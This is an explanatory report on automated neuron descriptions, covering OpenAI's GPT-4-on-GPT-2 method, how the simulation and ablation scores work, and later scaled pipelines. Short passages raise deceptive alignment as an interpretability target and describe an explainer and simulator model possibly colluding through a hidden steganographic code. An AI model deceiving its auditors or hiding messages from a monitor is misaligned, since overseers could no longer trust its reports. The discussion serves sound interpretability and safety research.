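# Explaining language-model neurons in short descriptions, and how this relates to mechanistic interpretability

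## What a neuron description is and what it leaves out

A neuron description is a short phrase in ordinary language about the kind of text that activates one neuron, a small computing unit inside a language model. A typical description would be "References to the 1980s". Researchers used to write these descriptions by hand after reading examples. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead asked GPT-4 to write a phrase covering text excerpts that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2. OpenAI, where the team worked, published the results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The Decoder's news report on the work, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works*, gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

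The subject model is the model under study, in this case GPT-2. The explainer is the model that writes the descriptions, and exemplars are the excerpts it works from. A description is accurate if the neuron fires on the text the description names and not on other text. The OpenAI team estimated accuracy by having GPT-4 predict each neuron's activity from the description alone. How much anyone learns about the subject model from an accurate description depends on what the neuron does inside that model.

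### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then processes each token's vector separately.

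Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates with the others through it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

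$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP, and $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits.

The neurons are inside the MLP. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula, which splits naturally into two steps:

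$$h = \mathrm{act}(xW_1), \qquad m = hW_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector that the MLP receives, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, and act is a nonlinear function that operates on each number separately. Each entry in the list $h$ is the activation of one neuron, and $h$ is typically four times as long as $x$. A neuron therefore consists of one column of $W_1$ (its input weights), the activation function, and one row of $W_2$ (its output weights).

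The simplest common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For each token, an MLP that uses ReLU multiplies a neuron's input weights by the corresponding entries of $x$ and adds up the products. If the sum is 3, the activation is 3, and the MLP adds three times the neuron's output weights to the residual stream. If the sum is −2, the activation is 0 and the neuron contributes nothing. A passage of 500 tokens thus yields 500 activations for each neuron. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired on a token when its activation there is positive. Interpretability researchers call the multiplication by the input weights "reading" from the residual stream and the multiplication by the output weights "writing" to it.

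One mathematical reason to study neurons individually is that the activation function acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which distinguishes the entries from arbitrary mixtures of them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, therefore call the neurons a "privileged basis", a set of directions that the architecture itself singles out. The residual stream has no such basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no particular reason to expect the 412th number in the residual stream to mean anything. The 412th neuron might, but this isn't guaranteed, since many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of text.

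Usage of the word "neuron" varies. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for interpretability research, lets users score an MLP at either its output or its hidden layer, and notes that most work in the field uses "MLP neuron" to mean a hidden unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a wider category, the "individual unit", which can be any single number computed from the input. This includes directions in activation space and the features of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity in a larger set of units), but not whole attention heads. The wider category is convenient because a method that needs only one number per token works equally well on any such unit, and researchers have applied the GPT-4 procedure to sparse autoencoder features with little change.

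### Gated neurons

GPT-2's neurons are of the plain kind described above. Most newer models have gated neurons, which are more awkward to describe. The usual design is SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families, while Google's Gemma models use a close relative, GeGLU. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights where a plain neuron has one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

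$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x_{\text{gate}}, x_{\text{in}}) = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}$$

where $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are the two weighted sums. Swish multiplies a number $g$ by $\sigma(g)$, a fraction that is close to 1 when $g$ is large and close to 0 when $g$ is very negative. A gate value of 5 comes out at about 4.97 and a gate value of −5 at about −0.03, so the gate in effect opens or shuts the neuron.

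When its gate is open, a gated neuron can have a positive or negative activation. With a gate value of 5, an $x_{\text{in}}$ of 4 gives an activation of about 20, and an $x_{\text{in}}$ of −4 gives about −20. The MLP adds a large multiple of the neuron's output weights to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts one in the second. The convention that a neuron fires when its activation is positive works for ReLU, but for gated neurons it leaves out strong negative activations that also affect the model.

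Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the sign of both a gated neuron's linear input weights and its output weights leaves the model's behavior unchanged, because the activation and the output weights both change sign and their product stays the same. Which end of the neuron counts as positive therefore depends on chance in training. A procedure that collects only the highest activations would pick out different texts before and after the reversal and could produce two different descriptions of functionally the same neuron, so a complete description has to cover both ends.

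### Labels before 2023, and OpenAI's aims

Researchers were labelling neurons before large language models existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field and its vocabulary, report that early work on language tied individual neurons to sentiment, syntax, bias or specific sequences of tokens, and that many of those studies checked the link by intervening on the network. Researchers in computer vision matched neurons with visual concepts from 2017 onwards, and later generated free-text labels for them. Much of the early labelling in both fields relied on a list of concepts drawn up in advance, so a neuron that responded to something outside the list could not get a correct label. Progress on transformers was slower. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of most of their analysis, and wrote that they had had much less success in understanding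 these layers than attention.

OpenAI presented its 2023 project as a way to reduce the human labour of interpreting neurons. Traditionally, a person looks through examples to find out what a neuron represents, but this does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. An explainer model can work through every neuron and is not confined to a fixed list of concepts. The project was also part of the third pillar of OpenAI's approach to alignment research, automating the research itself. OpenAI expected explanations to improve as models did, so that the method would keep pace with the systems it was meant for.

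OpenAI's long-term safety aim was to interpret its largest models and find alignment problems before and after deployment, because it may be difficult to detect from a model's outputs alone whether it uses biased heuristics or engages in deception. The Decoder's report on the paper singles out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under evaluation but would pursue other goals once in use. OpenAI wrote that its techniques were still far from revealing behaviours like dishonesty. The experiment also used a strong model to describe a weaker one, and if the strong model is untrustworthy, its descriptions may be too. The team hoped that smaller, trustworthy models could write the descriptions, or that using them would at least teach researchers enough to build better audits. In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, its later work on sparse autoencoders, OpenAI kept the same long-term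 hope and added a nearer-term one, that the features might help to monitor and steer models.

### Mechanistic interpretability and circuits

Neuron descriptions are usually considered part of mechanistic interpretability. Elhage and colleagues define this as an attempt to reverse engineer the detailed computations of a transformer, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Bereska and Gavves set an even more ambitious goal of completely specifying the network's computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode.

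Such work usually produces a circuit, which Arora and colleagues define as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on a particular task, meaning a small set of units and the connections through which they influence one another. A well-known example involves induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models without MLPs. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model tends to predict "B". An induction head contributes by attending from the current "A" to the token that came after an earlier "A" and raising that token's score. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has already marked each token with information about the one before it. The description "active on repeated text" would be true of the induction head but would leave out all of these steps.

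Whether such a label counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of the term, two of them technical. The broad technical meaning covers any research on a model's internals, which clearly includes neuron descriptions. The narrow one covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms. Here Saphra and Wiegreffe explicitly exclude work that correlates activations with particular inputs, which includes descriptions written only from exemplars. Some researchers want a still stricter definition, under which an explanation must follow the whole causal path from input to output. By that standard, even the induction head is only part of an explanation, because one would also need to know how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

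*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making in practical terms, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Whether neuron descriptions meet this standard matters more than what they are called.

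### Why the explanation is coarse although the unit is small

One can call a neuron description a low-granularity explanation, though this is not an established technical term. "Low-granularity" refers to the description, not to the neuron, which is about as small a part as anyone studies. GPT-2 XL, the version that OpenAI's team labelled, has 307,200 neurons. Each has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, and works together with thousands of others. A description gives only a few words about the text on which the neuron fires, and leaves out the weights, the connections and the algorithm to which the neuron belongs.

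"Coarse" usually has a different meaning in papers about circuits. When Arora and colleagues write that much circuit tracing operates at a coarse granularity, they mean that its units are large, such as entire attention heads. *CircuitKIT* makes the same distinction. Its "node" level gives one importance score to a whole attention head or MLP sublayer, while its finer "neuron" level scores every hidden unit separately. In that sense a neuron description is fine-grained, since it concerns a single neuron. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a study of vision models, uses a third meaning, which is how specific the concept in a label is. The concept might be the whole bird, with its species and colours, or just one of its parts. A very specific label can still be a low-granularity explanation in the sense this report used earlier. "The beak of a woodpecker"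 is more precise than "birds", but it also leaves out how the network arrives at the concept.

### The neuron that fires on full stops

OpenAI's list of limitations illustrates this gap with a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could be indicating that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. Suppose the description "full stops" is perfectly accurate, and the neuron fires on every full stop and on nothing else. If it is signalling a capital letter, its output weights raise the logits of capitalised words, either directly or through later layers. If it is counting, its output weights change some quantity in the residual stream that later layers use as a tally, and the next word may hardly be affected. The activations are identical in both cases, so examining more text would not distinguish them if one looks only at when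 the neuron fires.

The description also doesn't explain what causes the neuron's activity. The neuron's input weights might detect the full-stop token itself, or they might detect a signal, assembled by attention heads in earlier layers, that a sentence has just ended. These two mechanisms would produce nearly the same activity in ordinary prose. They would differ on "Dr." and "3.14", where there is a dot but no sentence has ended, and a description written from ordinary prose doesn't indicate how the neuron will respond in those cases. OpenAI noted that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation. The Decoder quotes the paper's warning that the lack of a mechanism "could cause our understanding to generalize incorrectly."

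We can ask three questions about any neuron: what makes it fire, how the model computes its activity from the input, and how that activity affects the rest of the computation. An accurate description written from exemplars answers only the first question. Sharkey and colleagues similarly separate explanations of what activates a component from explanations of its downstream effects.

For safety, the most pressing question is probably what effects a neuron has. Suppose an explainer labelled a neuron "false statements". The label would fit equally well whether the neuron helps the model avoid repeating a falsehood or helps it produce one. An auditor looking for dishonesty would need to know which, and would have to find out from the neuron's output weights or from experiments that change its activation.

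OpenAI's team did some work on these questions. The contributions list in the 2023 paper mentions experiments with ablation (switching a neuron off or replacing its activation to see what changes), attempts to explain neurons by the next tokens they make more likely, and tools for viewing the connection weights between neurons. But the main method and the published descriptions dealt with the text on which a neuron fires. OpenAI said it eventually wanted to automate the discovery and explanation of entire circuits, in which neurons and attention heads work together.

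## How a description is written and scored

Bills and colleagues used three steps to write and score a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. First, the explainer model writes a description from the neuron's exemplars. The simulator model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some test text. Finally, a program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations, called the simulation score. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

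### From exemplars to a description

The team ran a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which built on OpenAI's code, reports that the sample was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data. For each neuron, the team then took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), instead reports 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. In both accounts, the selected excerpts make up less than 0.1% of the sample and come from its high-activation extreme. Because only the highest activation in each excerpt counts, an excerpt with one very high activation ranks above one with many moderate activations.

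The exemplars go into a prompt together with their activations. *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining large language models"), a Chinese-language post that reproduces long extracts from OpenAI's paper, describes the format. Raw activations have a different range for each neuron, so the team converted them to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with the neuron's highest observed activation set to 10 and negative activations set to 0. Setting negative activations to 0 loses little in GPT-2, whose activation function never goes far below zero, but it would erase the whole negative range of a gated neuron.

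Each token is on its own line in the prompt, followed by the neuron's value for it. If fewer than 20% of the tokens in an excerpt have a value above zero, the prompt then repeats only those tokens, because the team found that this helped the explainer focus on them. The prompt also includes a few solved examples before the new neuron, with explanations written by researchers. One uses the sentence "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong". The neuron's value is 3 on "together", 7 on "ness", 1 on "town" and 0 everywhere else, and the explanation is "the main thing this neuron does is find phrases related to community".

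That opening formula leads to descriptions of one main thing that the neuron detects in the text. It is a poor fit for a neuron that fires on three unrelated kinds of text, or one whose main role is to suppress certain next words.

The format also makes prompts long. Lee and colleagues measured an average of 2,338 tokens per prompt and note that the paired layout takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the units of language models, still offers the format with newer explainer models, under the name *oai_token-act-pair*.

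### Simulating the neuron

The simulator receives the description and a test excerpt without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, gives an example where the description is "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". Given the text "if their applications are executed properly", GPT-4 predicts a 9 for the last token.

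The team used the probability that the simulator gave to each of the eleven numbers to calculate an expected value, rather than taking its most likely answer. This gives uncertain predictions an intermediate value. For example, if the simulator gives 0 a probability of 50%, 6 a probability of 30% and 10 a probability of 20%, the simulated activation is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.8.

Simulating one token at a time is the simplest way to do this, but it takes a separate run of the simulator for every token of every excerpt. The team instead wrote "unknown" beside every token and read off the probabilities at all positions in a single run. They included solved examples in which the entries change from "unknown" to real numbers at a random point in the sequence, so that a number is always a plausible next entry. Both methods require access to the simulator's probabilities. Lee and colleagues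 could not get these for GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as their simulator.

OpenAI wanted the simulator to interpret a description as an idealised human would. The score is wrong to the extent that the simulator fails to do this. One objection to the framework, made in the Taiwanese slides, is that a weak simulator gives even a precise description a low score. A simulation score therefore measures both the description and the simulator, which is one reason later researchers trained models specifically for simulation.

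### What the correlation measures

Write $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages over all the test tokens. The simulation score is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 when the description has nothing to do with the neuron.

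Suppose the real activations on a six-token test text are (0, 0, 8, 0, 10, 0). If a description covers both peaks, the simulator might predict (0, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0). The real activations average 3 and the predicted ones about 3.33. The numerator of the fraction is then 120 and the denominator about 121.1, so the score is about 0.99. If the description covers only the first peak, the simulator might predict (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). The numerator falls to 50 and the denominator to about 95.7, so the score is about 0.52.

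A description can also be too broad. If the simulator predicts both peaks correctly but adds a false one, as in (0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 0), the score is 0.70. Longer texts behave similarly. For a neuron that fires rarely and always at the same strength, a description that picks out all the right tokens and an equal number of wrong ones still scores about 0.71, even though half of its predicted activations are wrong. Overly broad descriptions did occur, and the paper's contributions list credits co-author Leo Gao with first noticing them.

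Multiplying every simulated value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the correlation. For example, the simulated values (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) also score 0.99 against the real activations above, although they are ten times smaller than the first prediction. OpenAI accepted this because the simulator works on an artificial scale from 0 to 10, whereas real activations can have any range, so the team assumed that one could recalibrate the simulated neuron to match the real one. Recalibration gives the simulated values the same mean as the real activations and a standard deviation $\rho$ times as large.

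The best straight-line fit to the real activations accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of their variance, where $\rho$ is the score. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, 0.5 to 25%, and 0.15 to only about 2%. Because the formula squares the deviations, most of the variance in a neuron whose activations are usually small comes from its few large ones. A description can therefore score well by getting the large activations right while missing much of the weaker activity.

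### Why the test mixes two kinds of text

The simulator's test excerpts differ from the exemplars the explainer used. Their choice greatly affects the score, and random text alone makes a poor test. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, neurons tend to fire rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity. If the neuron never fires in the sample, its real activations do not vary and the correlation is undefined. If it fires once, nearly the whole score depends on that token.

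Testing only on top-activating excerpts has the opposite problem. Suppose a neuron fires on years, but its description is "numbers". Most of the numbers in the top excerpts will be years, so the description will seem to work. Random excerpts also contain prices, page numbers and telephone numbers, where the simulator would predict activity but the neuron would not fire. Mixing the two kinds of excerpts gives the test enough real activity to measure and enough ordinary text to expose at least some overly broad descriptions. OpenAI called the score on this mix a top-and-random score and reported it alongside scores on random text alone.

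Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mixture. Many neurons fire on several unrelated kinds of text, so a short description may not be able to cover all their activity. A method for writing descriptions could plausibly describe the top excerpts correctly, so testing it on them shows how it might perform if researchers solved the problem of neurons that respond to unrelated text.

Top-activating text makes up a much larger share of the test than of the text a model normally reads, so a top-and-random score does not estimate how well the description works on ordinary text. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that focusing on the highest activations is a mistake in principle, because it finds that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread quite evenly across all inputs. If that holds for a given neuron, even a perfect description of its highest activations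 leaves out most of its effect on the output.

### Two checks on the score

OpenAI compared the correlation with a more demanding measure, which tests whether the simulated neuron could stand in for the real one. The team ran GPT-2 on a text, replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated values, and observed how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation, which removes everything specific to the text. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, slightly simplified here:

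$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

$m(x)$ stands for the model's output probabilities on text $x$, $n$ for the neuron's activation, $s(x)$ for the simulated values and $\mu$ for the average. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. It is averaged over the positions in the text. If the simulated values move the output by 0.02 and the fixed average moves it by 0.05, the ablation score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. A score of 1 means the simulated values left the output unchanged, and a score of 0 means they changed it as much as the fixed average did.

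Descriptions with higher correlations tended to have higher ablation scores, though the agreement was loose. Since ablation takes much more computation, the team used correlation for the rest of the paper. According to the extracts in *大语言模型的解释*, neurons with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6 on top-and-random text and 0.3 on random text. At 0.3, the simulated neuron disturbs the output 70% as much as fixing the neuron at its average activation would. One likely reason is that correlation gives so much weight to the peaks, while on random text the neuron affects the output mostly through smaller activations.

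For the second check, the team showed human contractors the same excerpts that the simulator was given, with the activations marked in colour, and asked them to rate and rank five descriptions of each neuron. GPT-4's descriptions of a given neuron were similar, so the team got five different ones by varying the solved examples in the prompt or asking for a numbered list of possible explanations. The contractors generally preferred higher-scoring descriptions.

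When one model writes a description and a copy of that model reads it, the description could in theory be a private code that informs the model but is useless or misleading to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this "steganography", and the Taiwanese slides raise the question of whether the explainer and the simulator might collude. The human ratings make this unlikely here, and in its main procedure OpenAI prompted GPT-4 without training it to get high scores. The worry is more serious for Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a more recent method in which one copy of Claude describes an activation and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description. Anthropic trains the first copy to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which could reward a private code if one emerged.

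Human approval is a fairly lenient test, however. Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. They gave descriptions from OpenAI's original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. In a separate sample of neurons above the same threshold, descriptions from that prompt had an average simulation score of only 0.23, though with the weaker simulator. A person who looks at a few highlighted excerpts can find a description convincing even if it predicts little about the neuron's activity on other text.

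### Scores across GPT-2 XL

OpenAI said that the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, and their mean score was about 0.15, according to the National Taiwan University slides. Lee and colleagues got a similar mean of 0.12 when they reran the original prompt on 480 randomly chosen neurons, ten from each layer, using their substitute simulator and GPT-4 as the explainer.

The slides present the description about performing actions correctly or properly as a success; it scored 0.42. They class another description, "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", as a failure, because a person who looked at the same neuron concluded that it fires after a spelling mistake. That description still scored 0.14, about the average for the dataset.

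GPT-4 also described one neuron as finding "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions", whereas the human answer was that it fires when a pattern breaks. In both failures, the exemplars share a relation between a token and the text before it rather than a topic, and that relation is hard to see in a column of tokens and numbers. GPT-4 sometimes succeeded with neurons of this kind, including one it described as finding "descriptive comparisons, especially similes".

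OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with descriptions that scored at least 0.8. It took this score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. It also remarked that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a later audit, reports high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

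Their position in the network may help explain why. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fall with depth. Early layers are close to the input, and a neuron there may simply respond to a particular word. To measure how much of a neuron's activity depends on the current token alone, OpenAI built a lookup table that ignores context and predicts the neuron's average activation for each token. The team found many of its less trivial neurons, including simile neurons, by comparing descriptions with baselines of this kind.

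Descriptions written by people scored only slightly higher than GPT-4's, with a mean of 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variance. If GPT-4's writing were the main problem, the human descriptions should have scored much higher. The small gap suggests other causes. Many neurons may have no accurate short description, or GPT-4 may simulate neurons badly even from good descriptions. Probably both contribute. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept for which people have no word. Atkinson and Feucht report that even the best simulators predicted activations less well than people did.

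For real neurons, there is no known correct description that researchers could use to separate these causes. OpenAI therefore made a small set of "neuron puzzles", invented activation patterns whose correct explanations the team chose in advance. Researchers can compare a description directly with the correct explanation, without a simulator. Lee and colleagues later used 19 of these puzzles to compare prompts, but with so few cases, their results were only borderline statistically significant.

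### Attempts to raise the scores

A description can be improved by looking for evidence against it. The exemplars are the texts on which the neuron fires most, so they contain few near misses. In the revision procedure, GPT-4 generates possible counterexamples to its description, GPT-2 runs on them, and GPT-4 rewrites the description using the activations. In an example from the Taiwanese slides, GPT-4 first described a neuron as finding "all". New sentences containing "all" failed to activate it strongly, and GPT-4 revised the description to "not all". OpenAI reported that revision raised scores. This step is the closest in the project to an experiment, since it tests a prediction on text chosen for the purpose, but it still only examines when the neuron fires.

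OpenAI also varied the sizes of the three models. More capable explainers wrote better descriptions, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Larger simulators predicted activations more accurately. The subject model's size had a stronger effect, but in the opposite direction. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. These results cast doubt on the hope that descriptions would keep pace with AI development, because the models that matter most for safety are much larger than GPT-2. Better explainers would have to raise scores faster than growth in the subject models lowers them, and there was no sign of that in the 2023 experiments.

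The team also tried changing the subject model. They trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one suggested by co-author Gabriel Goh, and got higher scores. A sparse function sets more activations to zero, so each neuron plausibly responds to fewer kinds of text. But this doesn't help explain existing models, and a developer would have to accept any loss in performance from the new function.

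### Searching for directions that are easier to describe

The last approach was to describe weighted combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, whose activations at token $t$ form a list $h_t$. A list of 6,400 weights $v$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, and the weighted sum $v \cdot h_t$ gives one number per token, just as a neuron does. A single neuron is the direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. If the model spreads its concepts over many neurons, some directions should be easier to describe than any neuron.

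The team looked for such directions by starting from random weights and alternating between two steps. In the first step, GPT-4 described the current direction from its top excerpts and simulated its activations from the description. In the second, the team held the simulated values $s_t$ fixed and adjusted $v$ to increase the correlation between $v \cdot h_t$ and $s_t$. The correlation changes smoothly with the weights, so the team could use its gradient to choose the adjustment. They then repeated both steps with the adjusted direction.

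In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of the neurons OpenAI had described. The result shows that the layer's activity contains a good deal of information that fits short descriptions, even though few of its individual neurons do. This supported the suspicion that the neuron is often the wrong unit to label.

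A direction's high score is weak evidence that GPT-2 itself uses that direction. The neurons came from GPT-2's training, while the team adjusted the directions to raise the score, so the comparison favours the directions. With the simulated values fixed, adjusting a direction is in effect a linear regression that predicts GPT-4's numbers from 6,400 variables. If the layer's activations carry any trace of whether a word is capitalised, for example, some weighted sum of them will track "capitalised words" fairly well, even if the trace is a by-product that no later layer uses. Checking the direction on new text guards against a chance fit, but it cannot establish that the model uses the information.

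In GPT-2, the 6,400 activations in a layer influence the rest of the model only through the output matrix $W_2$, which turns them into 1,600 numbers for the residual stream. At least 4,800 independent directions in the layer's activation space must therefore map to zero. If an optimised direction were one of these, changing the layer's activations along it by any amount would not affect the model's output. The simulation score would not reveal this, because its calculation does not use $W_2$.

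## Cheaper and better explainers and scorers

Later pipelines kept OpenAI's three steps but changed how each one works. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a revised version to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, at a cost of about $0.046 per neuron. Their organisation, Transluce, released the descriptions as a database.

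### Exemplars from both ends of a neuron

Because Llama's neurons are gated, the team collected two sets of exemplars for each neuron, one with its highest activations and one with its lowest, and described each set separately. The two sets are often related. For example, one neuron has its highest activations on text such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast", and its lowest on text about the Pacific Northwest. OpenAI's procedure ignored negative activations, so it would have missed the neuron's response to text about the Pacific Northwest.

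The excerpts came from a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web text. The team split them into three equal parts and used the first to write descriptions, the second to choose among those descriptions, and the third for a final test.

OpenAI had shown the explainer exemplars as lists of tokens, each beside a number for its activation, which breaks up the sentences. Choi and colleagues instead left the text intact and put brackets around the tokens with the highest activations. This hides the exact values but makes the excerpts much easier to read, and it led to higher simulation scores. Adding more than one solved example to the prompt or asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores. The team suspected that both changes made the explainer's answers less varied. That would matter because the pipeline relies on choosing among different descriptions, but it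 doesn't explain why extra examples also lowered scores when the explainer wrote only one description.

### Sampling many descriptions and keeping the best

For each end of a neuron, the explainer writes $k$ candidate descriptions, each from a slightly different prompt with 10 to 20 exemplars. The simulator scores every candidate on 25 new excerpts (20 top-activating and 5 random), and the pipeline keeps the candidate with the highest score. The team found this method, called best-of-$k$ sampling, the most effective way to improve the descriptions.

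One neuron in the last layer shows why. Its exemplars include a passage in capitals from a notice to shareholders, a Russian sentence about data sets and an Italian sentence about black holes. One candidate description, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01, and another, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08. A third listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The neuron responds to a sequence of letters, while most of the candidates described a topic. Four of the five scored below 0.3, so a pipeline that sampled only one description would probably have stored a bad one.

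The average score of the best candidate rises with $k$, quickly at first and then more slowly. Choi and colleagues fitted a power law that levels off, which has the form

$$\rho(k) \approx \rho_\infty - c\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is the ceiling and $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, the team would need four times as many samples to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. The curve fitted to values of $k$ up to 25 correctly predicted the scores from 26 to 50. The team could therefore estimate in advance what a larger budget would buy, and also see that sampling alone would not take the explainer past a certain score.

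A candidate can also get the highest score partly by luck, because it happens to suit the 25 excerpts. To check this, the team rescored the winning descriptions of 100 neurons on new excerpts. The scores fell by only 0.04 on average, so most of the gain was not due to luck.

### Training a simulator and a smaller explainer

With 25 candidates for each end of each neuron, the pipeline had to score about 23 million descriptions. OpenAI's simulator was too slow because it needed a large model and a long prompt. The team instead fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that takes a description and an excerpt and directly predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.

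An ideal training set would pair real activations with accurate descriptions, but the team needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. It therefore trained a first simulator on about 2,100 neurons, using candidate descriptions picked at random. The team then used this simulator to rank the candidates for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the final simulator on the top-ranked descriptions.

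The team improved the explainer in a similar way, by distillation, which means training one model to imitate selected outputs of another. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each end of 2,000 neurons, and the team fine-tuned the same model to produce the highest-scoring description directly from the exemplars. The team estimated that the original model would need 150 samples to match the distilled model with 50. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on the distilled model's descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher. The published database nevertheless contains GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, because the team could generate those faster.

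Writing the candidates cost $15,951 in OpenAI fees, and scoring them took 2,891 GPU hours, worth $5,174. The total of $21,125 covers both ends of every neuron, so each candidate cost less than a tenth of a cent to write and score.

### What "better than a human" means here

Choi and colleagues compared their automated descriptions of 100 random neurons with descriptions written by a human expert. The automated descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher for 75 of the neurons. The difference is statistically significant, so it would probably hold for other neurons of the same model. The test doesn't show whether it would hold for descriptions by other people, because one person wrote all the human descriptions.

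That person was one of the paper's authors. Four experts had tried the task, and the team chose the one with consistently higher scores, so the baseline is stronger than an average annotator. The expert could also run the simulator and revise a description to raise its score. But the expert tried about three descriptions per neuron, in under four minutes, while the explainer had 25 attempts. Some of the machine's advantage may come from its extra attempts, since the best of three samples from the explainer would also have scored lower than the best of 25.

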